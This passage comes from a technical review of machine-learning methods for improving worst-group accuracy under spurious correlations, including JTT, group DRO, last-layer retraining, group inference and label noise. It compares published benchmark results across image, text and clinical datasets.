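These are worst-group accuracies. The X-ray task is to detect pneumonia in images from two sources. AFR's gain there came with a fall in average accuracy from 95.3% to 70.1%. AFR took 6% more time than ERM. Just Train Twice, which trains a second full network with extra weight on the first one's errors, took about three times as long as ERM.

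AFR still uses group labels, because Qiu and colleagues chose γ, the penalty and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. A few labels can be enough. With 0.5% of the Waterbirds validation labels, AFR got nearly its full gain, while DFR overfitted the few examples and did worse than ERM.

On CelebA, weights based on errors go mostly to blond women, because they are the second-worst group and outnumber blond men by about 16 to 1. Qiu and colleagues trained a separate network to find the most balanced weights possible from the class labels and the first network's predictions. It failed too, which shows that these inputs don't contain enough information to balance the groups. With weights based on the true groups, refitting on the same 20% reached up to 86%.

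*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) used a simpler method, holding out part of the training set and refitting the last layer on it with balanced classes. This raised worst-group accuracy without extra data or labels, even for model selection, so the paper called it a "free lunch". The gain was puzzling because the held-out part was as skewed as the rest. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that refitting did not improve on ERM when the held-out set kept the group balance of the training set. It attributed the gains of both the class-balanced method and AFR mainly to indirect group balancing, much as class weights in CelebA favour blond men.

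### Class balancing when the whole network trains

Fine-tuning a whole pretrained network gives it more room to memorize, and the balancing method then matters more. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) compared resampling, weighted losses and subsampling as ways to balance classes. They trained without early stopping until the loss was close to zero, and for about three times the usual number of steps on CelebA.

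On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both resampling and weighted losses, and ended no better than with unbalanced classes. LaBonte and colleagues believe the networks overfitted the small group within the smaller class, such as blond men, whose examples were repeated or given more weight. Well-tuned early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse. Subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, where it discards most of the landbirds on water. It raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA, where it keeps every blond man and discards people from the larger class, in which men and women are almost equally common. Idrissi and colleagues had advised against subsampling by class, but this result suggests the advice should depend on which classes contain the small groups.

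LaBonte and colleagues also propose combining subsampling with resampling, by discarding only part of the larger class and then resampling to balance the rest. For example, cutting the landbirds to twice the number of waterbirds would keep about 111 of the 184 landbirds on water, and each waterbird would appear twice as often as each landbird instead of 3.3 times as often. The combination beat the other methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On CelebA it made the collapse less severe but did not beat subsampling.

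LaBonte and colleagues found that, within a class, the ERM features of minority groups varied more along their main direction than those of majority groups, even after class balancing. They suggest that this difference may cause the accuracy gap, but they have not shown that it does.

### Generating the balanced set

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates rare examples instead of collecting them. It uses CLIP, a pretrained image and text model, to group the training images of each class into clusters, which stand in for the unknown groups. It then fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce images from each cluster. With this generator it creates extra training images, mostly for rare clusters, and a small set with the same number of images per cluster (after merging near-duplicates). It refits the last layer on this small set.

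The table gives worst-group accuracy separately for the two uses of generated images. For the generated balanced set, it shows the best result among three set sizes. The last column shows results with real validation images that have group labels.

| Dataset | ERM | Extra training images | Generated balanced set | Both | Real balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2% | 77.5% | 88.6% | 89.5% | 89.7% |
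| CelebA | 44.6% | 49.8% | 82.6% | 85.7% | 62.8% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 70.3% | 73.4% | 79.1% | 69.5% |

Most of the gain on Waterbirds and CelebA came from refitting the last layer. But the comparison with real images on CelebA is misleading, because Luo and colleagues ran DFR only once, without the ℓ1 penalty or the averaging over several subsets. Standard DFR scores 88.3% on CelebA, which is higher than even their full method. These omissions may not explain the whole difference, since Kirichenko and colleagues still got about 85% from a single fit and 86% without the penalty.

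Luo and colleagues also claim consistent gains over ERM, but on MetaShift their smallest generated set (44 images) gave 62.6%, below ERM's 64.2%. A set of 132 images gave 73.4%. Generated images seem to be a useful substitute when the groups are unknown, but the method depends on clusters that happen to follow the spurious attribute and on a generator that can produce the rare combinations.

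## Which group labels are needed, and what can replace them

Group labels are used to set the weights during training, to choose hyperparameters and the stopping point on validation data, and to measure worst-group accuracy on test data. These uses require very different numbers of labels. On CelebA, about 80% of the images are in the training set, so a method that doesn't need group labels for training avoids most of the labelling.

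The table shows what each method needs. The model selection column follows the usual practice in tests of worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Training | Model selection | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | Validation group labels | Test group labels |
| Class balancing | Class labels only | Validation group labels | Test group labels |
| Group balancing | Every training example | Validation group labels | Test group labels |
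| Group DRO | Every training example | Validation group labels | Test group labels |
| CVaR | None | Validation group labels | Test group labels |
| ARL | None, if other features identify the groups | None (tuned for overall AUC) | Test group labels |
| Just Train Twice | None | Validation group labels | Test group labels |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | A held-out set for the last layer | Validation group labels | Test group labels |

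Idrissi and colleagues count CVaR among the methods that use attribute labels, but its weights depend only on the losses. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists CVaR among the methods that need no group labels for training.

### Finding groups in a first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT) replaces training labels with the errors of a first network. It has four steps:

1. Train a network with ERM and regularization for a small number of passes, T.
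2. Collect the training examples that this network misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Repeat each of these examples λ times in the training data.
4. Train a new network with ERM on the enlarged dataset.

Training of the first network has to stop before it memorizes the small groups, or the error set will be almost empty. Both the number of passes T and the upweighting factor λ need tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 40 to 60 passes on Waterbirds, 1 to 10 on CelebA and 1 or 2 on the text datasets, with λ between 4 and 100.

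On Waterbirds, the error set of Liu and colleagues contained 87.5% of the images of waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. That works out to 49 of the 56 images, in a set of about 257. The last column of the table shows each group's share of the data if λ were 50.

| Group | Share of training data | Share of error set | Share after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 73% | 1% | 21% |
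| Waterbird on water | 22% | 53% | 44% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 27% | 20% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 19% | 14% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, a large group. Repeating the set still weakens the spurious correlation, because 24% of the waterbirds would then be on land, up from 5%, and about half of the landbirds would be on water. It also corrects much of the class imbalance. JTT is therefore better described as rough rebalancing than as a way to recover the groups.

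Some apparent mistakes in the error set may be useful. Liu and colleagues show waterbirds on water where the water is hard to see. A network that relies on obvious water would fail on these pictures too, even though their group label puts them in the easy majority.

On CelebA, the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men, but about three quarters of the set was blond women, the group that also got most of the weight in AFR. On MultiNLI, the error set contained 67.1% of the worst group, but that group made up only 2.2% of the set, compared with 1.0% of the training data, so repeating the set can do little for the worst group in particular.

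### Other ways to infer groups

*Learning from Failure* (2020) trains two networks together, one deliberately biased and one meant to avoid the bias. The biased network uses generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct class. This loss focuses training on examples the network already predicts well (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023). Its gradient is p^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, the factor is 0.93 for an example at p = 0.9 and 0.20 for one at p = 0.1, so the network keeps strengthening whatever easy rule it learned first.

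The other network then weights each example by its relative difficulty:

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + other network's loss)

Suppose the biased network has a loss of 3.0 on a picture of a waterbird on land and 0.05 on a picture of a waterbird on water, and the other network has a loss of 0.5 on each. The pictures then get weights of 0.86 and 0.09. These weights change throughout training. Liu and colleagues avoid such interleaved updates in JTT because the updates generally make training unstable. They also train the first network with ordinary ERM instead of amplifying its bias.

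GEORGE, the method in *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), trains a network with ERM, clusters the examples of each class by the network's features, and runs group DRO with the clusters as groups. This can produce several groups per class, while JTT only separates misclassified examples from correctly classified ones. For each labelled subclass on which ERM did badly, GEORGE found a cluster that contained most of that subclass's examples, with better precision than chance.

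*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), or EIIL, searches for a division of the data that reveals an initial network's reliance on a spurious feature. It gives each training example a probability of belonging to one of two environments and adjusts these probabilities to violate an invariance condition as much as possible. It then trains a new model to do well in both environments. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) recommends this approach for fairness problems where the data lacks demographic labels.

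One version of the condition asks whether multiplying the network's scores by a constant would lower the loss in an environment. For logistic loss and an example with margin z, the derivative with respect to that constant, at a value of one, is

−z / (1 + e^z)

The gradient of the loss with respect to a constant that multiplies the scores is −0.24 for a correct prediction with a margin of 2 and 1.76 for an error with a margin of −2. More confident scores would lower the loss on correct predictions and raise it on errors. The division with the largest gradients therefore puts all the correct predictions in one environment and all the errors in the other. With two classes and one constant, EIIL would find the same examples as JTT if both used the same first network.

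### When the network learns the spurious feature later

JTT, *Learning from Failure* and EIIL all need a first network that relies mainly on the spurious feature. They usually get one because networks tend to learn simple spurious features before the features that really indicate the class. GEORGE depends less directly on the order of learning, but its clusters still have to separate the groups.

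Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, tested what happens when a network learns the spurious feature more slowly. One dataset in their SpuCo benchmark has four classes of scenes, such as residential and recreational places, and uses generated objects as the spurious feature. In training, 98.5% of the recreational scenes contain sports equipment, and the other classes have their own usual objects. The sports equipment is always a golf ball in the fast version of the dataset, but it can be a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball in the slow version. The network takes longer to learn the more varied equipment. The images are otherwise the same.

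The comparison includes two other methods. SPARE clusters a network's outputs within each class after a few training epochs and samples from each cluster according to its size. SSA trains a network to predict group labels, using the labelled validation data and its own confident predictions on the training data. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Source of training groups | Fast version | Slow version |
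|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | Inferred from errors | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Inferred from outputs | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Inferred environments | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| SSA | Predicted from validation labels | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Group balancing | True labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | True labels | 64.7% | 65.5% |

JTT lost 7.7 points and SPARE lost 4.1 on the slow version, although ERM improved. Joshi and colleagues found that the inference methods assigned more minority examples to the majority group on this version. This fits the explanation that a network still learning the spurious objects also uses the scenes, so it classifies some minority examples correctly.

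The broader claim that group inference struggles with slowly learned features does not fit EIIL. EIIL scored slightly higher on the slow version than on the other, and about the same as group DRO with true labels, though 4 points below group balancing. The test also weakens the shared assumption without reversing it, because the network learns the objects before the scenes in both versions.

### Choosing a model without group labels

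Methods that infer groups for training still need a way to choose T, λ and the other settings. Idrissi and colleagues compared selection by worst-group validation accuracy with selection by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives the resulting worst-group test accuracy, averaged over the four standard datasets.

| Method | Selected by worst group | Selected by average | Loss in points |
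|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 |
| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 |
| Class resampling | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 |
| Group resampling | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 |

In these experiments, validation group labels mattered more than training group labels. With validation group labels, class resampling came within 4.3 points of group DRO without using any training group labels. Removing the validation group labels lowered every method's score by at least 10 points and changed the ranking. Group subsampling moved into first place, and JTT fell below ERM.

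Average accuracy is a poor guide because small groups hardly affect it. On CelebA, a half-point drop in accuracy on non-blond people would cancel a 40-point gain on blond men.

Yang and colleagues looked for a better rule that uses only class labels. They trained many models on six datasets and compared rules for when to stop training. The table shows how far each rule fell below an oracle that always picked the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy.

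| Stopping rule | Six-dataset average | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | −1.8 points | −5.0 points |
| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | −2.7 | −4.4 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | −2.7 | −6.1 |
| Highest worst-class F1 | −5.1 | −13.4 |
| Highest overall AUC | −8.4 | −12.2 |
| Highest overall accuracy | −15.0 | −18.6 |

The 15-point loss for overall accuracy is close to what Idrissi and colleagues found, so the two papers' results differ less than they may seem to. Overall accuracy is a bad rule, and using worst-class accuracy instead removes most of the loss. But the six datasets did not include Waterbirds or MultiNLI, and the table covers only the choice of stopping point. Yang and colleagues report an average loss of less than 2%, compared with using validation group labels, when worst-class accuracy was also used to choose hyperparameters.

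Selection matters so much because the methods are sensitive to their settings. Joshi and colleagues found that the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings gave. Tuning also takes a lot of computation for methods that infer groups, since each setting can require inferring the groups again and then training another network. Joshi and colleagues estimate that tuning these methods takes about 100 times as much computation as tuning others.

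Joshi and colleagues suggest checking the inferred groups against the labelled validation set before training the second network, which saves computation but still requires validation labels. The accuracy of the inferred groups correlated strongly with the final worst-group accuracy, though less strongly for SPARE.

Even with correct labels, accuracy on a small validation group is a noisy measure. CelebA's validation set has only 182 blond men, so picking the best of many models by their accuracy on this group will depend partly on luck.

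### When class can stand in for group

A class's accuracy is the average of its groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. In CelebA's validation set, 94% of the blond people are women. A model that is right on 95% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men has a class accuracy of 91.7%. A second model that is right on 92% of the women and 80% of the men has a class accuracy of 91.3%. If blond is the worst class for both, selecting by worst-class accuracy favors the first model, even though its accuracy on blond men is half that of the second.

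A similar problem arises when class weights replace group weights in training. In *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) refitted the last layer of trained networks on half of each validation set. They compared refitting without weights, with class weights and with group weights. In their coloured-digit dataset, 90% of the digits in each class have that class's usual colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

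| Dataset | No weights | Class weights | Group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Waterbirds | 87.4% | 91.4% | 90.9% |
| CelebA | 44.3% | 73.9% | 86.1% |
| Coloured digits | 91.8% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| MultiNLI | 65.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% |

Class weights were enough on CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare and mentions of an identity are only weakly related to toxicity. They were also enough on Waterbirds, but only because its validation set balances backgrounds within each class.

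On CelebA, class weights achieved about 70% of the gain from group weights, but blond men were still heavily outnumbered within their class. On the coloured digits and MultiNLI, where the classes are almost equal in size, class weights made little difference. Class labels can therefore replace group labels when class imbalance causes most of the problem, but not when the small group is rare within its own class or when the classes are balanced and the attributes are not.

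### Wrong group labels

Annotators make mistakes, and Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence of error rates of up to 40% in class labels for images. They expect attribute labels to have similar problems. To study the effect, they assume two classes of equal size and a minority group in each, with a share π of all the data. The two majority groups then have a share of 1/2 − π each. If each attribute label is wrong with probability p, the labelled share of a minority group becomes

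π_noisy = (1 − p)π + p(1/2 − π)

Balancing the data with these labels gives each true minority group a share of

(1 − p)π / (4π_noisy) + pπ / (4(1/2 − π_noisy))

The table applies these formulas to minority groups that each have 2% of the data.

| Wrong attribute labels | Labelled minority share | Correct members of labelled minority | True minority share after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% | 25.0% |
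| 5% | 4.3% | 44% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 27% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 14% | 3.8% |

With only 5% of the labels wrong, most of the examples labelled as minority come from the majority group, so balancing gives much of the extra weight to examples that do not need it. For linear models trained with squared error on a symmetric mixture of groups, Stromberg and colleagues prove that group weighting and subsampling steadily lose worst-group accuracy as the share of wrong labels rises, and match ERM when half the labels are wrong. The result assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the variance that discarding examples adds.

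They also added errors to real attribute labels and compared both methods with their own, regularized annotation of domains (RAD). RAD applies the idea behind JTT to the last layer. It first fits a linear classifier to the unbalanced data with a strong ℓ1 penalty, so that this classifier relies on a few spurious features. It then fits the final classifier, giving extra weight to the examples the first one misclassified. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

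| Dataset and method | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, group subsampling | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
| CelebA, group weights | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 78.7% |
| CelebA, RAD | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI, group subsampling | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| MultiNLI, group weights | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| MultiNLI, RAD | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 68.5% |

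RAD's scores stay constant as label noise increases because it does not use attribute labels for training. Stromberg and colleagues claim that it beats methods that use group labels at only 5% noise, but at that level group subsampling still scored higher on CelebA, and group weighting still scored higher on MultiNLI. RAD scored highest on both datasets at 10% noise and above. Wrong attribute labels made little difference on Waterbirds and CivilComments because the attributes in the refitting data were already fairly balanced.

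All the methods in this comparison, including RAD, used correct group labels for model selection. This matters because wrong labels can also hide a failure. For example, a network might correctly classify 60% of a minority group with 2% of the data, as above, and 98% of the majority group in the same class. If 5% of the attribute labels in the test set are wrong, the network's accuracy on the minority group will appear to be about 81%. A project with a limited budget for checking labels should therefore check the validation and test sets first.

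Like CVaR, JTT tends to emphasize examples with wrong class labels along with rare ones. If 5% of the class labels in CelebA were wrong, about 8,100 training images would be mislabelled, compared with 1,387 images of blond men. Stromberg and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Oh and colleagues that even small amounts of class-label noise can badly harm most two-stage methods like JTT.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

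Correct labels can still describe the wrong groups. Suppose a labelled group has accuracy A and contains an unlabelled subgroup that makes up a share s of it. The accuracy on the subgroup can then be as low as

1 − (1 − A)/s

or zero if this is negative. A group accuracy of 90% guarantees at least 50% for a subgroup that makes up a fifth of the group, but guarantees nothing for one that makes up a tenth. Group DRO with the original labels has no way to give the subgroup extra weight, and worst-group accuracy does not reveal the failure.

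Dividing the data too finely is safer in principle. If every true group is a union of labelled groups, its loss is an average of their losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. But finer division leaves fewer examples in each group. One irrelevant yes-or-no attribute would double the number of groups in Waterbirds and could split the 56 waterbirds on land into two sets of 28, making both the weights and the validation scores noisier.

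A dataset can also have several spurious features when the designer knows of only one. In UrbanCars, a set of car pictures, both the background and an object near the car are spurious. Li and colleagues, who made the dataset, found that methods which helped the groups affected by one feature often harmed those affected by the other. Joshi and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each of the same methods and improved worst-group accuracy by 23% on average. But they selected the settings using validation labels for all eight groups, which required knowing about both features.

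Clustering sometimes finds a group that the annotators missed. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, *No Subclass Left Behind* treats images without a coloured patch as one subclass. GEORGE often split them into several clusters, which lowered its score for recovering the labelled subclass. On inspection, the subclass contained two distinct kinds of image, so part of the apparent error came from the labels used to judge the clusters.

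## Head-to-head results on image, text, clinical and tabular data

A few large studies have compared most of the methods described so far. They disagree about how much group DRO improves on fixed weights, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how thoroughly each team tuned the simpler methods.

### Fixed weights against group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, group resampling (which they call upweighting) and group DRO, using a ResNet50 for images and BERT for text. On each image dataset, they tried three strengths of the ℓ2 penalty for every method. For group DRO, they also tried six values of its adjustment for group size at one of those strengths, so it had eight settings while the other methods had three. On MultiNLI, they trained every method for three epochs without an ℓ2 penalty. They stopped all runs at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

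The table gives worst-group test accuracy with its standard error.

| Dataset | ERM | Group resampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% ± 1.9 | 88.0% ± 1.3 | 91.4% ± 1.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8% ± 3.7 | 83.3% ± 2.8 | 88.9% ± 2.3 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% ± 1.6 | 64.8% ± 1.6 | 77.7% ± 1.4 |

On the image datasets, resampling alone achieved most of the improvement. Group DRO beat resampling by about 2 standard errors on Waterbirds, 1.5 on CelebA and 6 on MultiNLI. These standard errors account for the limited number of test examples but not for variation between training runs, so the Waterbirds and CelebA results are weak evidence that group DRO is better.

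The adjustment for group size may explain group DRO's lead on Waterbirds. Without it, group DRO reached at most 86.0% in the regularization experiments, below the 88.0% for resampling, although those experiments tried fewer settings. Resampling had no comparable way to give the smallest group more than an equal share. On CelebA, group DRO reached 88.3% without the adjustment, so its lead there does not depend on the adjustment.

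Average accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.0% for ERM, 95.1% for resampling and 93.5% for group DRO. On the other two datasets, resampling and group DRO had nearly the same average accuracy, one to two points below ERM.

### Fifty settings for every method

Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same, larger tuning budget: 50 random combinations of settings per dataset, each run five times, for a total of 7,000 runs across seven methods and four datasets. They searched over the learning rate, ℓ2 penalty and batch size, and kept the model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. They fixed group DRO's step size at 0.1 and do not list its adjustment for group size among the settings.

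The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs. The last column averages the three datasets other than MultiNLI.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Average | Without MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 61.3 ± 2.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 ± 0.2 | 75.6 ± 7.7 | 67.8 ± 1.6 | 67.5 ± 1.9 | 74.1 | 76.3 |
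| Class resampling | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 0.6 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 76.2 | 78.8 |
| Class subsampling | 82.4 ± 1.7 | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 51.2 ± 3.0 | 64.9 ± 1.4 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Group resampling | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 72.0 ± 1.9 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| Group subsampling | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 71.8 ± 1.4 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 78.8 | 82.2 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.2 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 80.5 | 81.3 |

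Group DRO has the highest average, but its whole lead comes from MultiNLI, where it beats the next-best method by 8.4 points. On the other three datasets, it ties with group resampling and falls slightly behind group subsampling. Idrissi and colleagues tested for significant differences among the three methods that train with group labels and found one only on MultiNLI. With five runs per method, the test could easily miss a difference of two or three points.

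Worst-group accuracy varied by at most 2.7 points across the five best settings of each method that used group labels in training. For class resampling, which does not use group labels, it ranged from 52.6% to 68.3% across the five best settings on CivilComments. Someone who can do only a few runs may therefore gain more from group labels than the averages in the table indicate.

Subsampling does well with a small fraction of the data. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks in these datasets are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining data.

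### Why MultiNLI is different

Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that a network that relies on negation words in MultiNLI still has to learn other features to do well, because those words appear in only about 7% of the training pairs. They suggest that balancing the groups completely removes the mild correlation between negation words and labels, but also limits what the network can learn, because subsampling discards most of the data and resampling with early stopping never draws some of it. Group DRO can shift the weights less drastically.

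Subsampling does well on Waterbirds and CelebA but not on MultiNLI. It keeps a similarly small share of all three datasets: 4.7% of Waterbirds, 3.4% of CelebA and 4.4% of MultiNLI (9,126 of 206,175 pairs). The amount of discarded data therefore can't fully explain the difference. The missing data may matter more on MultiNLI because judging whether one sentence follows from another takes more examples than recognizing blond hair.

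Resampling fits the conjecture less well. The best run on MultiNLI stopped after two passes, by which point it would have drawn about 64% of the largest group at least once. It used far more of the data than subsampling did but scored only 0.7 points higher. It would also have drawn each of the 1,521 rarest pairs about 45 times, so repetition seems more likely than missing data to have hurt this method. Sagawa and colleagues likewise suspected that their resampled model overemphasized the rare group.

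On MultiNLI, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.7% worst-group accuracy by training a network on all the data and then refitting only its last layer on a group-balanced set. This suggests that balancing the groups hurts accuracy on MultiNLI only while the network is learning features.

Group DRO doesn't always lead when the correlation between class and attribute is weak. On CivilComments, where the correlation is even weaker than on MultiNLI, group DRO scored below both group resampling and group subsampling. The only direct evidence Idrissi and colleagues give for their conjecture is one sentence pair, which they describe as cherry-picked. Neither comparison tried fixed weights between ERM and full balance, which would be a useful further test.

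### Twelve datasets with class labels only

Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they drew 16 random hyperparameter settings, chose the best on validation data and reran it with three seeds. Their main results assume that attributes are unknown in both training and validation, so they selected models by worst-class accuracy.

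The name "group DRO" is misleading in this setting because the algorithm has no group labels. It treats each class as a group and shifts weight towards the class with the highest loss. DFR also balances classes. The table also includes classifier retraining (CRT), which trains a network and then refits its classifier with class-balanced sampling.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, 12 datasets | Without MIMICNotes and CXRMultisite |
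|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.9% | 58.8% |
| CVaR | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1% | 57.9% |
| Class-weighted loss | 63.6% | 61.8% |
| Class resampling | 64.3% | 63.4% |
| Group DRO on classes | 64.5% | 63.1% |
| CRT | 66.1% | 64.8% |
| DFR on classes | 66.2% | 65.4% |

The last column leaves out two clinical datasets whose scores look inconsistent. In the main results, ERM scores 80.4% on MIMICNotes and 50.1% on CXRMultisite. In the appendix results with known attributes, it scores 18.7% and 0.0%, even though those models were chosen by oracle selection, which uses worst-group accuracy on the test set. Oracle selection should not give much lower scores than selection without group labels, so the two sets of results probably measure something different on these datasets. Leaving them out barely changes the order of the leading methods.

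Class resampling and group DRO on classes are practically tied, so updating the weights during training added nothing on average when the groups were just the classes. Group DRO's 4.6-point gain over ERM comes mostly from three datasets. It gained 33.0 points on CheXpert (chest X-rays), 10.7 on CelebA and 9.1 on CXRMultisite, but only about 0.2 points on average over the other nine. The three datasets with large gains all have strong class imbalance, which is the one problem that class labels can correct.

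DFR's lead over group DRO comes mostly from Waterbirds, where DFR scored 89.0% and group DRO 73.1%. DFR refits the last layer on validation data, and in the Waterbirds validation set, balancing the classes also balances the groups. CRT scored 76.3% on Waterbirds, but its average was within 0.1 points of DFR's, so refitting the classifier seems to help even without this advantage.

CVaR had a lower average than ERM, largely because of MultiNLI, where it scored 48.2% and ERM 66.4%. With oracle model selection, CVaR reached 63.0% on that dataset, so its low average may be due as much to the difficulty of choosing its settings as to the method itself.

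### What group labels add

The appendix to Yang and colleagues' paper gives results with attributes known in both training and validation, so resampling, weighted losses, group DRO and DFR can use the real groups. These scores are upper bounds because the models were selected using test results (oracle selection), which a practitioner would not have. They may also overstate the performance of methods whose results fluctuate.

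| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | Group resampling | Group-weighted loss | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 75.5% | 77.7% | 86.9% | 78.6% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 62.6% | 64.1% | 87.4% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| CivilComments | 63.7% | 68.7% | 73.3% | 72.5% | 70.6% | 69.6% |
| MultiNLI | 66.8% | 63.0% | 72.3% | 68.8% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| MetaShift | 82.6% | 84.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.6% | 85.4% |
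| MIMIC-CXR | 68.9% | 68.6% | 71.9% | 71.6% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| MIMICNotes | 18.7% | 23.0% | 68.0% | 60.5% | 72.6% | 6.7% |
| CXRMultisite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 19.4% | 19.3% | 22.2% |

The results on the first four datasets match the pattern that Idrissi and colleagues found. Group DRO scored highest on MultiNLI, but its average over Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments was 79.4%, compared with 79.5% for group resampling and 83.0% for the group-weighted loss.

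Group DRO also came first in two cases on the clinical data. On MIMIC-CXR, a set of chest X-rays, it beat resampling by 2.5 points. Class and attribute are almost unrelated in that dataset, and even the smallest group has 7,846 training images. A group's size may therefore be only weakly related to how hard it is to classify, in which case weights based on loss should have an advantage over weights based on counts.

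The results also depend on how fixed weights are implemented. Resampling and weighted losses are both meant to give every group the same influence, but their scores differ by 9.2 points on Waterbirds and 7.5 on MIMICNotes, in opposite directions. If a paper included only the weighted loss, group DRO would look clearly better than static reweighting on MIMICNotes and clearly worse on Waterbirds.

### Why the scores disagree

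The next table shows the ERM and group DRO scores from the three comparisons. The scores from Yang and colleagues are their results with known attributes.

| Dataset | Sagawa and colleagues, ERM / group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues, ERM / group DRO | Yang and colleagues, ERM / group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% / 91.4% | 85.5% / 87.1% | 69.1% / 78.6% |
| CelebA | 47.8% / 88.9% | 79.7% / 86.9% | 62.6% / 89.0% |
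| MultiNLI | 66.4% / 77.7% | 67.6% / 78.0% | 66.8% / 76.0% |
| CivilComments | – | 61.3% / 69.9% | 63.7% / 70.6% |

The scores for MultiNLI and CivilComments are close across papers. The baseline changes most on the image datasets. ERM scored 21.8 points higher on Waterbirds and 31.9 higher on CelebA in the second paper than in the first, while group DRO scored 4.3 and 2.0 points lower. As a result, group DRO's advantage over ERM on Waterbirds shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6.

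The larger search probably explains much of ERM's improvement. Sagawa and colleagues trained all image models with batches of 128 and tied the learning rate to the penalty. Idrissi and colleagues searched over both and tried batches as small as two, and their best ERM setting for Waterbirds used batches of four. They also chose every setting and stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy, so group labels influenced these ERM models even though the training loss didn't use them.

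Group DRO may have scored low on Waterbirds in the third paper because Yang and colleagues didn't tune the ℓ2 penalty. Their search included the learning rate, the batch size and the step size for the group weights. Strong regularization can matter a great deal for group DRO on Waterbirds, so leaving it out of the search puts the method at a disadvantage. Their 78.6% is close to the 76.9% that Sagawa and colleagues got with standard regularization. In 2026, Jo and colleagues reported 90.6% for group DRO, close to the original result.

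Pretraining can matter as much as the choice of method. Yang and colleagues varied the pretraining of vision transformers, another type of image network. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 51.2% after pretraining on 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, 69.9% with 14 million pictures and 82.7% with 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. DFR scored 80.4% with the smallest pretraining set, less than ERM with the largest.

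On CheXpert, the same change from the smallest to the largest set raised ERM's score only from 40.4% to 48.7%, perhaps because collections of photographs contain little information about X-rays. The choice of language model also matters. On CivilComments, ERM scored 66.2% with BERT and 14.7% with GPT-2, and refitting the last layer raised the GPT-2 score only to 51.9%.

### Results by kind of shift

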